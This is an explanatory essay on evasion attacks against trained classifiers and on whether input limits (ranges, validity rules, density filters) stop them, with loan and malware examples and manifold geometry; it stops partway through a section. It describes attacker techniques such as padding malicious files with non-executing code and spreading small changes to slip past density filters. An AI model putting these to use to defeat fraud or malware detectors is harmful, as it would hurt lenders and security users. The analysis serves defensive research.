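# Do limits that keep inputs close to the data protect classifiers from evasion?

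## What the limits are and who has to obey them

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, and antivirus companies use them to detect malicious files. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier gives it the wrong label. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of such attacks to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters with a few careful changes that left the message readable. About ten years later, researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images, where the changes can be too small for a person to notice.

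Many altered inputs also look unlike ordinary data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, suggest informally that altered images fool a network because they lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". If that is right, an obvious protection is to require every input to stay close to the data. How well this works depends on what counts as close and who has to comply.

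Take an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and whom a bank's classifier turns down. Wachter and colleagues propose that the bank tell her what would have changed the outcome: with an income of £45,000, she would have got the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision, which the bank supplies to explain the decision it made. To find one, a program looks for the record closest to the applicant's record $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels differently:

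$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two records. Attackers can run the same search.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who gets the loan another way. The bank's online form asks how many pets she has, which she will probably never have to prove, so she reports two more than she has. Her ability to repay hasn't changed, so neither has her true class, which is what the input really is, whatever label the classifier gives it. The false form is an adversarial example, an altered input whose label is wrong while its true class stays the same.

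An attacker modifying a malicious file has less freedom, because the file still has to do its damage. Biggio and Roli describe a common solution: adding instructions that never run. A detector that analyzes the file's contents without running it may then label it harmless, even though it is just as dangerous. They point out that the added instructions have no effect on a detector that monitors the program as it runs.

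### Ranges, rules and density

Suppose a bank's past applications show yearly incomes between £6,000 and £250,000, up to 40 open accounts, up to 80 accounts in total and loans of up to £40,000. Every loan runs for 36 months at 1% interest a month. Six imaginary applications show how the possible limits differ.

| Application | Yearly income | Open accounts | Total accounts | Loan | Monthly instalment | Range limits | Validity rules | Density limit |
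|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 6 | 14 | £10,000 | £332 | passes | passes | passes |
| B | £900,000 | 6 | 14 | £10,000 | £332 | fails | passes | fails |
| C | £30,000 | 14 | 6 | £10,000 | £332 | passes | fails | depends on the estimate |
| D | £30,000 | 6 | 14 | £10,000 | £325 | passes | fails | probably passes |
| E | £9,000 | 38 | 78 | £40,000 | £1,329 | passes | passes | fails |
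| F | £45,000 | 6 | 14 | £10,000 | £332 | passes | passes | passes |

A range limit sets a minimum and a maximum for each feature separately. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) used the lowest and highest values in its loan training data as the limits. DiCE, a method for generating several counterfactuals at once, lets its user set the ranges in advance, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025).

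Ranges are easy to state but still allow many unrealistic inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam, an earlier grade average and race, which the data code as 0 or 1. Their search for counterfactuals returned races of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. Limiting race to values between 0 and 1 removes the negative numbers but leaves the fractions. When they forced race to be a whole number, the search changed the grade average instead, to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Switching to a distance function that accounted for how widely each feature varies brought the averages back to normal.

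Applications C and D fail because of how their features fit together. A validity rule is a relation between features that every real record satisfies. Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts; a patient's lowest recorded blood pressure cannot exceed the highest, to borrow an example from *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025). Simonetto and colleagues found ten such relations in their loan data. One of them ties the instalment $I$ to the loan $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

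$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For £10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, this gives a monthly payment of £332, so application D is off by £7. Similar rules apply to program files. In the same study's malware data, the number of system functions a file lists individually cannot exceed the total it declares, so an attacker who adds harmless-looking functions must also raise the total.

The data manifold is the thin, lower-dimensional part of the input space in or near which real data lie. In the loan example, each record has four numbers: loan, rate, term and instalment. The formula fixes the instalment once the other three are known, so real records lie on a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. Raising the loan and recalculating the instalment to match is an on-manifold change, while changing the instalment alone moves the record off the manifold. Freiesleben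 explains why this might matter for security. He notes that the manifold of natural images is tiny compared with the space of all possible images, and that a classifier has to extrapolate away from its training data, so its labels there deserve little trust.

Application E breaks no rule and stays within every range, but it is very unusual because the instalments exceed the applicant's income. A density limit catches such cases by requiring an input to be sufficiently probable under an estimate of the data distribution, usually written $p(x) \geq \tau$ with threshold $\tau$. *ACE* (2025), a method for generating explanations, compares the density around a candidate with the density around its nearest neighbours, and discards the candidate if the neighbours' average density is at least 1.5 times as high. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*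 (2026) measures density within the class the applicant wants to join, because a record in a dense region can be surrounded by rejected applicants. It warns that a high $\tau$ may make the recommended change difficult or impossible.

A density estimate does not replace the rules. Application D differs by a few pounds from thousands of genuine records, so a smooth estimate will probably accept it.

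For photographs nobody can write down the equations of the manifold, so researchers learn it with a generative model, a model that learns the data distribution and can produce new samples. A common choice is the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a short code $z$, called a latent vector (strictly, into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over such codes), and the decoder turns a code back into an input. Training maximises

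$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is high when the decoder rebuilds the input accurately. The KL term keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve, so that a random code also decodes to something realistic. The whole expression never exceeds $\log p(x)$, so it is a conservative estimate of density. If the code has ten numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions in the input space, which is the model's estimate of the manifold. One can then encode and decode a new input and measure how far the result is from the original. Researchers also search along the surface for misclassified inputs, called on-manifold adversarial examples. The method also works for tables. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses such a model to produce extra training records. Any limit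 built this way inherits the model's mistakes. The learned surface may cross regions that hold no real data, and it may miss rare but legitimate inputs.

### Three places to put a limit

A limit can apply to the explanations a system publishes, the attacks a tester assumes, or the inputs the classifier accepts.

Designers of explanation methods limit what a system publishes mainly for the reader's benefit. *CounterFlow* (2026) notes that a plain search for a nearby record can end at an input that is improbable under the true data distribution. For images, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore asks for changes that a person would find plausible, and interprets this as staying within the data manifold. Companies also worry about what explanations give away. *Strategic Classification* (2015) observes that classifiers are often kept secret for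 fear of manipulation, especially in credit scoring. A bank that publishes only ordinary-looking counterfactuals tells a would-be attacker less, but it doesn't restrict what she writes on the form, and she may learn the rest elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports that attackers who can only submit inputs and read the answers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 attempts. That many attempts would be much harder to make with loan applications than with files submitted to a virus scanner. A density limit on explanations also might not have concealed the trick of reporting three pets instead of one, because three is an ordinary number of pets.

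Testers apply limits to simulated attacks. Biggio and Roli include these limits in the description of the attacker, along with the attacker's goals and knowledge. A tester might, for example, allow only changes that leave a malicious program working. The choice of limits can greatly change the result. Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network in 2021 on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and attacked its decisions on 4,000 loans that had ended in default. They assumed that an attacker could submit only applications that satisfied every rule and could not change 19 features controlled by the lender. A standard attack designed for images changed the label in 22% of cases, but all its altered applications broke a rule, so its success rate was 0%. A search that included the rules among its goals succeeded on 97.48% against the same classifier, so a bank that had run only the image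 attack would have wrongly thought the classifier safe.

*TabularBench* later found the same problem in data on credit, phishing, botnets and hospital patients: tests that ignore the rules overstate robustness and can lead to the wrong choice of defence. Limits that are too strict also make a system look stronger than it is, because they forbid simulated attacks that a real attacker could carry out. An assumed limit is a forecast of what attackers will be able to submit, and something in the real system has to enforce it, such as a file format, a figure the lender calculates for itself or a check on inputs before they are accepted.

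That check is an input filter, which rejects inputs judged unlike the data before they reach the classifier. *TabularBench* describes a system in which a monitor looks for broken rules, quarantines any offending record and returns a rejection. This is the only case in which a limit binds the attacker directly, and it binds only the record she submits. Application F in the table, for example, passes every limit whether the applicant earns £45,000 or earns £30,000 and lies.

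### Real changes and cosmetic ones

Suppose the first applicant reads her explanation, finds a better job and returns with an income that really is £45,000. The classifier's label changes, but she has not evaded it, because her income has actually risen and her true class has quite possibly changed too.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by what a person's action causes. Gaming changes only the classification, while improvement also changes the true label. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who adds contributions becomes a better engineer if contributing teaches the skill, but only gets a better classification if people contribute because they are already skilled. The record looks the same in both cases,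 so no limit on the record can separate gaming from improvement.

Explanations can lead people to become qualified or only to appear so. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) compare earning a master's degree with installing a tool that posts automatic daily updates to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A standard counterfactual explanation may recommend either, since it only has to change the classifier's decision. They favour a method that recommends the easiest action likely to make the applicant qualified, which is different from requiring the changed application to resemble the data.

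The distinction also changes what counts as an error. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, write $x^f$ for the record a person submits after responding to the classifier $f$. Earlier work counted a mistake whenever $f(x^f) \neq y_x$, where $y_x$ is the true class of the original record. Shrivastava and colleagues instead compare $f(x^f)$ with $y_{x^f}$, the true class after the change. If an applicant becomes a reliable payer and gets a loan, the approval is a mistake under the older formula but correct under theirs. In the simplest case, a cut-off on a single score, the best cut-off for a lender who counts improvement is never higher than for a lender who treats every change as cosmetic.

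Their model assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features, so that anyone who moves to a better region becomes as reliable as the people already there. This is reasonable when people change their savings or coursework, but wrong when they invent pets. Anyone who expects a density limit to stop evasion makes a similar assumption, that a record that looks like a good payer's belongs to a good payer, which is mostly true in data that nobody has tampered with.

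The true class of a file is usually clearer. A malicious file is still malicious after its author adds harmless features. If the author deletes the harmful code, the file becomes harmless, and a detector is right to let it pass. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true class, because experts disagree about them or because they could never occur. For example, no law student has a grade average of −1.6, so it makes little sense to ask whether a classifier labels such a student correctly.

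### Measuring how strict a limit is

Measuring a filter's strictness takes two numbers, the share of attacks it stops and the share of legitimate inputs it rejects, because a filter that rejects everything also stops every attack. Similarly, NIST says that systems that look for anomalies in security data need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

Honest inputs usually far outnumber attacks, so a filter that rejects even a small share of honest inputs can block more of them than attacks. In the network traffic that Simonetto and colleagues used in 2021, 0.74% of the training records came from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. If 100,000 records had that proportion and all 740 botnet records were disguised, a filter that stops 90% of attacks and rejects 1% of honest inputs would block 666 attacks and about 993 honest records. The other 74 attacks would reach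 the classifier, which might still catch them.

Range limits set at the extremes of the training data reject hardly any honest inputs, and a validity rule that holds for every record rejects none, apart from clerical errors. A density limit involves a trade-off, because raising $\tau$ rejects more honest inputs as well as more adversarial ones. The designer can choose in advance what share of honest inputs to reject by setting $\tau$ so that, say, 1% of a fresh sample of honest records fall below it. The filter will keep rejecting about 1% of honest inputs as long as their distribution stays the same.

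Nobody can fix the share of attacks stopped in the same way, because it depends on which attacks are used. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and it recommends testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A filter that stops 90% of attacks designed to fool only the classifier may stop far fewer when the attacker also tries to evade the filter.

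## How much room a density or range limit leaves: the geometry

### Directions that the data leave free

In the loan example, application D understated the monthly instalment by £7. Let $h(x)$ be the difference between the instalment on a form and the one the formula gives, which is zero for every genuine loan. Now take any classifier with score $f(x)$ and add a multiple of this difference:

$$f_\lambda(x) = f(x) + \lambda\,h(x)$$

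Every genuine record keeps its old score, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A bank could test its classifier on a million genuine loans without learning whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 1,000. But those two values give application D scores that differ by 7,000. An applicant who discovers $\lambda$ can choose the error that gets her the loan.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues that extends this to any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. One can add to the classifier a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has almost any chosen slope in directions leading off it. The training method, rather than the genuine data, therefore determines how the classifier behaves off the manifold. The 2026 paper adds that this behaviour isn't completely arbitrary, because the network's limited capacity and the regularising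 effect of its training constrain it.

The idea that decision boundaries run close to the data dates back to at least 2016. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) credits Tanay and Griffin with a mathematical analysis of the linear case that year. The paper itself proposes that a network's boundary first settles along the image manifold and then bends into shallow dimples around the examples of each class. In this model, the boundary lies a short distance above or below each image, off the manifold.

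Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain how ordinary training produces this sensitivity. For example, if every photograph has a grey border whose pixels always have the value 0.5, a weight $w$ on a border pixel adds $0.5w$ to every score, just as a constant term would. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts both border weights and constant terms because they affect the scores on the training data in the same way. The trained network therefore has weights on pixels that carry no information, and an attacker can change the score by changing those pixels.

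### The dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song also proved how the size of an attack depends on the gap $g = D - d$ between the $D$ numbers in an input and the $d$ dimensions of the data. In their model the data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and a record in cluster $r$ is

$$\tilde{x} = Mx + \zeta^{(r)} + \omega$$

Here $x$ holds the $d$ informative numbers, and $M$ places them in the larger space without changing distances. All records in a cluster share the random offset $\zeta^{(r)}$, whose coordinates each have variance $\tau^2$. The term $\omega$ is small noise. The classifier is a two-layer network trained to convergence by gradient descent.

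The proof needs several assumptions. The cluster centres lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin in nearly perpendicular directions, individual records stay near their centres, and the noise has length at most 1. The shared offsets must be small enough to keep the clusters distinct but large enough, across all $g$ spare dimensions, to influence the weights. Under these conditions the network labels new records correctly with high probability. Yet for any such record there is, again with high probability, an off-manifold change $z_\perp$ that flips the label and has size

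$$\lVert z_\perp\rVert_2 = O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}}\right), \qquad \lVert z_\perp\rVert_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

The first expression bounds the total length of the change, and the second bounds the largest change to any one feature. Here $c$ is the share of clusters in the smaller class. If $\tau^2$ falls in proportion to $d/D$, the bound on total length levels off as the gap grows, while the single-feature bound shrinks towards zero, roughly as $\sqrt{\log g / g}$. For changes along the manifold, the single-feature bound levels off at a value of order $\sqrt{d}$.

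With enough features, each one changes so little that almost any range with some slack will contain it, so range limits are unlikely to stop the evasion. Density limits have a better chance because they depend on the total length of the change, which need not shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't show whether they succeed, because that depends on how much legitimate inputs vary in the same directions.

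The 2024 experiments by Haldar and colleagues show why the distinction matters. They put grey borders of increasing width around handwritten digits and trained a network on each version. With wider borders, smaller attacks were enough to reduce accuracy. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs at three resolutions. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension stayed between about 12 and 31. All the networks were about 99% accurate on unaltered images, but those trained at higher resolutions were easier to attack.

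A filter could reject every image whose border isn't exactly grey, and no legitimate image would fail, however many border pixels there were. High-resolution photographs are harder to filter because camera noise affects every pixel, and the filter has to tolerate that noise. A wide gap makes the classifier fragile, but under a limit the attacker can exploit that fragility only where legitimate inputs are also noisy.

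### How little of the surroundings training covers

One way to remove the freedom is to train on altered inputs as well. Adversarial training does this by searching, around each training example, for the change of size at most $\epsilon$ that does most damage, and teaching the network the right label for it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, asked how much of the space near the data this covers. They call the dimension gap the codimension. To be safe against every change of size $\epsilon$, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold, but the training examples supply only a set of balls inside the tube. With $n$ examples on a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ of dimension $d$, and $\epsilon$ small compared with the manifold's bends, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most

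$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{D}{2}+1\right)}\cdot\frac{n\,\epsilon^{d}}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M})}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. For a flat two-dimensional sheet, with examples on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet itself, the bound simplifies to $\pi/D$. In 100 dimensions the balls fill at most 3.1% of the tube, and in 1,000 dimensions at most 0.3%. The sheet is the same size in both cases and has the same number of examples on it.

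Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this in 2018 on two parallel sheets, one for each class. With 450 training points, adversarial training at $\epsilon = 1$ still left successful attacks smaller than 1, and the attacks needed became smaller as the codimension grew. Raising the number of points to 6,498 helped without solving the problem. (In a companion test on two circles, nearly all the attacks pointed within 20 degrees of straight off the manifold.)

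A nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler method that gives each input the label of the closest training example, did better. With only 450 training points, it withstood every attack tried on the two sheets. An input moved straight off one sheet is still closest to an example on that sheet until it gets about halfway to the other. So codimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile, because how it labels inputs between and beyond its training examples also matters. On handwritten digits, however, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, and some of the altered digits began to look like the other class.

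Work on larger networks suggests that inputs can still vary in many directions without leaving a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions withstood attacks better, but even the best had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs. The procedure may overstate the dimension somewhat, because it starts from noise that already varies in every direction and stops as soon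 as the network is confident. But the fact that so little adjustment is enough also suggests that the training photographs only loosely constrain how the network classifies other inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier computes the score

$$s = u + \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i x_i$$

where $u$ is an on-manifold feature and the $x_i$ are off-manifold features. In honest inputs each $x_i$ varies around zero, independently of the others, in a bell curve with standard deviation 0.05. The attacker needs to raise the score by 2 and would rather leave $u$ alone, because changing it might be expensive or might alter the true class. To begin with, let there be 100 off-manifold features, each with weight 1 and each starting at its average.

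A range limit of three standard deviations lets every feature rise by 0.15. The attacker can raise all 100 features at once, which adds 15 to the score, over seven times what she needs. Yet about 24% of honest inputs break the same limit, because each of their 100 features has a 0.27% chance of falling outside its range.

A density filter looks at the features jointly. For independent bell curves, the natural measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the squared deviations after dividing each by its standard deviation:

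$$m^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{x_i}{0.05}\right)^2$$

An honest input has an $m^2$ of 100 on average, one for each feature, and 95% of honest inputs have an $m^2$ below about 124. A filter with its cutoff there would easily catch an attacker who moved every feature by three standard deviations, since her $m^2$ would be 900. But it allows her to move all of them by 1.1 standard deviations together, and this raises the score by

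$$0.05 \times \sqrt{100 \times 124} \approx 5.6$$

That is still nearly three times what she needs. Keeping the rise below 2 would require a cutoff below 16. Legitimate inputs average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so fewer than one in a billion billion would pass.

The attack is hard to catch because it only has to raise each feature by 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations. If the attacker starts with every feature at its average, the altered input has an $m^2$ of 16, which makes it look more ordinary than almost any honest input. If she can only add 0.02 to the existing values of an honest record, the expected $m^2$ rises from 100 to 116, and she still gets past the filter about 70% of the time.

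Suppose a single feature with a weight of 10 replaces the 100 features. A filter that passes 95% of honest inputs lets this feature move by 1.96 standard deviations, so the score rises by at most 0.98. The attacker must get the remaining 1.02 by changing $u$. The table adds an intermediate case with ten features.

| | 1 feature, weight 10 | 10 features, weight 3.16 | 100 features, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
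| Typical honest distance from the manifold | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Rise possible within three standard deviations per feature | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Honest inputs outside those ranges | 0.3% | 2.7% | 24% |
| Rise possible under a density filter that passes 95% of honest inputs | 0.98 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Honest inputs lost if the density filter holds the rise to 2 | 0.006% | 10% | nearly all |

The three classifiers are equally sensitive in one sense: in each, the shortest off-manifold change that raises the score by 2 has length 0.2. For a cutoff $c$ on $m^2$, the largest possible rise is

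$$0.05\,\sqrt{c}\;\lVert w\rVert$$

and the length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert$, is 10 in every column. Only the cutoff differs. Honest inputs with 100 noisy features typically lie 0.5 from the manifold, so the filter has to admit inputs at that distance. Their noise points in random directions and mostly cancels out in the score, while the attacker can spend the same allowance in the one direction that counts. With a single noisy feature, honest inputs typically lie only 0.05 away, and a change of 0.2 stands out.

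With a single feature, a density filter and a range limit that reject the same share of honest inputs are the same limit. With two or more features in this example, the density filter is tighter. But under either limit, the possible rise grows roughly in proportion to the number of features if the weight on each feature stays the same.

### When the assumptions change

The example assumes that the attacker knows the weights. If she doesn't, and moves the features in a random direction as far as the 95% filter allows, the score typically changes by about 0.56, up or down. But if the system returns its score, she can find the weights with 101 queries, one for a starting input and one for changing each of the 100 features on its own.

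The bank also knows the weights and could use them in its filter. Across honest inputs, the total contribution of the 100 features to the score has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A filter that used only this total and rejected 5% of honest inputs would let the score rise by just 0.98, as in the single-feature case. The protection a filter gives therefore depends heavily on whether it measures how unusual an input is overall or in the directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

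In a real network there are many such directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for successive perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over the first 50 directions, and in the ordinary network even the changes needed to reach it along the fiftieth were hard to see. If a filter in the worked example had to check 50 directions, including the attacker's, and still pass 95% of honest inputs, it would allow a rise of about 4.1. The directions also differ from image to image, which makes them harder to build into a filter.

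The largest possible rise in the score also depends on how the features are correlated. For bell-shaped data, it is $\sqrt{c}$ times the standard deviation that the off-manifold features give the score in honest inputs. If every pair of the 100 features has a correlation of 0.1, their total varies much more than if they were independent, and the same filter allows a rise of about 18. If a validity rule instead forces the features to add up to a constant, an attacker who obeys the rule cannot raise the score through them. The filter needs an accurate estimate of these correlations, which is hard to get with many features and few records.

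Curved manifolds and nonlinear scores have no comparably simple formula. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, offers a general theory based on the smallest change, $\phi(x)$, that takes a record $x$ on the manifold across the decision boundary. If the attacker's budget rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + t$, for small $t$, the share of records that become newly vulnerable within a geometrically uniform region grows as

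$$t^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m-q}{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of the manifold, $q$ is the number of directions along it in which $\phi$ stays constant to a first approximation, and $\beta$ describes how $\phi$ increases in the other directions. In the ordinary case $\gamma$ is 1, so doubling a small increase in the budget roughly doubles the number of newly vulnerable records.

This law concerns the attacker's budget, and Huang derives no numerical bound on how strict a density limit must be. The attacks in the theory may also leave the manifold on their way to the boundary. A density limit could be represented by removing paths that pass through improbable regions. This cannot decrease $\phi$, but calculating any increase would require details of the classifier and the data, as it did in the worked example.

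### How training changes the answer

A designer who cannot tighten the filter can try to make the classifier less sensitive. In the example with 100 features, reducing every weight from 1 to below 0.36 brings the possible rise under the 95% density filter to less than 2. Under the three-standard-deviation range limit, the weights must be below 0.13 to achieve the same result. Either way, the attacker has to change $u$, and the limits reject no more honest inputs than before. Accuracy doesn't fall, because these features carry no information about the class.

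Getting a network to shrink such weights is harder. In their simulations, Haldar, Xing and Song tried weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. It helped slightly, but the networks remained vulnerable off the manifold. They expect adversarial training to help more, because if the training data include changes in every direction, the data fill the whole space and the dimension gap disappears. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's volumes suggest that this might take a great many examples. Still, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter, and that it had a much stronger effect than the choice of architecture.

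Shrinking off-manifold weights is the wrong remedy, however, when the off-manifold features are useful. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its slightly different terminology, on-manifold features vary a lot, while off-manifold features vary little but may still distinguish the classes. An earlier version, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of birds and insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most birds from most insects, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. To separate all of them, a classifier must also use the presence or absence of a beak.

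Gradient descent learns about wings much faster than about beaks. Its step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one, and steps of that size make slow progress elsewhere. In the theoretical model, the classes overlap in the high-variance features and separate cleanly in the low-variance ones. If $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature, the number of steps needed to bring the weights within $\delta$ of their best values grows as

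$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} \;\;\text{(on-manifold)}, \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} \;\;\text{(off-manifold)}$$

If wing length varies 20 times as much as the beak feature, the beak's weight takes on the order of 400 times as many steps to learn. This delay is hard to see in the training loss, which falls quickly to a level set by the overlap between the classes. If the overlap is small, the network appears to have finished learning. The proofs cover only logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, so the evidence for ordinary networks is experimental.

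The networks in those experiments trained for much longer than usual, without adversarial training. On two sets of small greyscale images, handwritten digits and items of clothing, the loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but resistance to attack kept improving as training continued to 1,000 passes. It improved faster with a second-order method, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction. With that method, the networks withstood attacks on about 80% of the digits and 40% of the clothing images when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier work had reported 3.5% for digits after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for 4,000 passes with a standard method withstood attacks on about 60% of images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, compared with the usual 0% after ordinary training.

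These figures may overstate robustness. The attack follows the slope of the loss, and after thousands of training passes a network can be so confident that the slope almost vanishes. Some attacks may therefore have failed even though an adversarial example was nearby. Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness with a standard collection of strong attacks, which would be a useful check here. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals between layers. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different kind of decision boundary that leaves less room around the data.

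If the gains hold up, longer training and a density limit should complement each other. A classifier that relies too much on wing length will mislabel some insects with long wings, and no density limit can reject an input for having an ordinary wing length. Once the classifier relies on the beak, an attacker has to use an input with something between a beak and no beak, which no real animal has. This is close to the single-feature column of the table, where even a lenient filter works well.

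## Errors that remain when inputs stay exactly on the manifold

Suppose a bank could ensure that every application its classifier sees lies exactly on the manifold. An attacker could no longer move an application off the manifold, but she could still look for a realistic one that the classifier gets wrong. How far she has to look depends on how common these errors are and on the shape of the manifold.

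### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied these errors in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using artificial data whose manifold has an exact formula. Each input is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and form one class, and the rest lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 and form the other. If an attacker changes an input but not its length, the input stays on the same sphere and its true class stays the same, so a label that becomes wrong is a real error.

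"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The attack took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled the point to its original length to keep it on the sphere, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. From random starting points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

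Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen to any classifier that makes errors. Let $\mu(E)$ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then, approximately,

$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability $q$. The proof asks which shape keeps a given amount of error as far as possible from everything else. On a sphere the answer is a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator. A cap containing 1% of the sphere therefore has to start just 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10, and a typical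 point is only about that far from it. Any other arrangement of the same 1% puts errors closer on average.

The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, the classifier must reduce its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

A density limit doesn't help here, because every point on a sphere is equally probable. Even a filter that rejected 99 of every 100 errors would only raise the maximum average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.17. Gilmer and colleagues add that, on these data, the errors an attacker finds are the same kind as those that occur by chance, so a filter would have no sign of tampering to detect.

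The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the researchers trained one. It computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and assigns the input to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if each of the 500 weights lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With 50 million training points, all the weights were in that range. With only 1 million, 325 of them fell outside it, although the estimated error rate was still about $10^{-20}$. On a typical input the wrong weights average out, but an attacker can put the input's whole length into a single coordinate with a wrong weight. When the researchers started from a perfect set of weights and kept training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss, which such rare inputs barely affect.

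The other condition is that the manifold itself has a high dimension. For the photographs in the previous section, estimates of that dimension ranged from about 12 to 31. On a sphere of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, errors covering 1% of the surface can lie about 0.5 from a typical point, which is over a third of the distance between two random points. Gilmer and colleagues' attack also found no errors when they trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, though it could have missed some.

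### Moving inputs to the nearest manifold point

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended the analysis to data without a simple formula. They assume that a generative model $g$ produces every genuine image from a latent vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. They then define two kinds of robustness for an image $x$:

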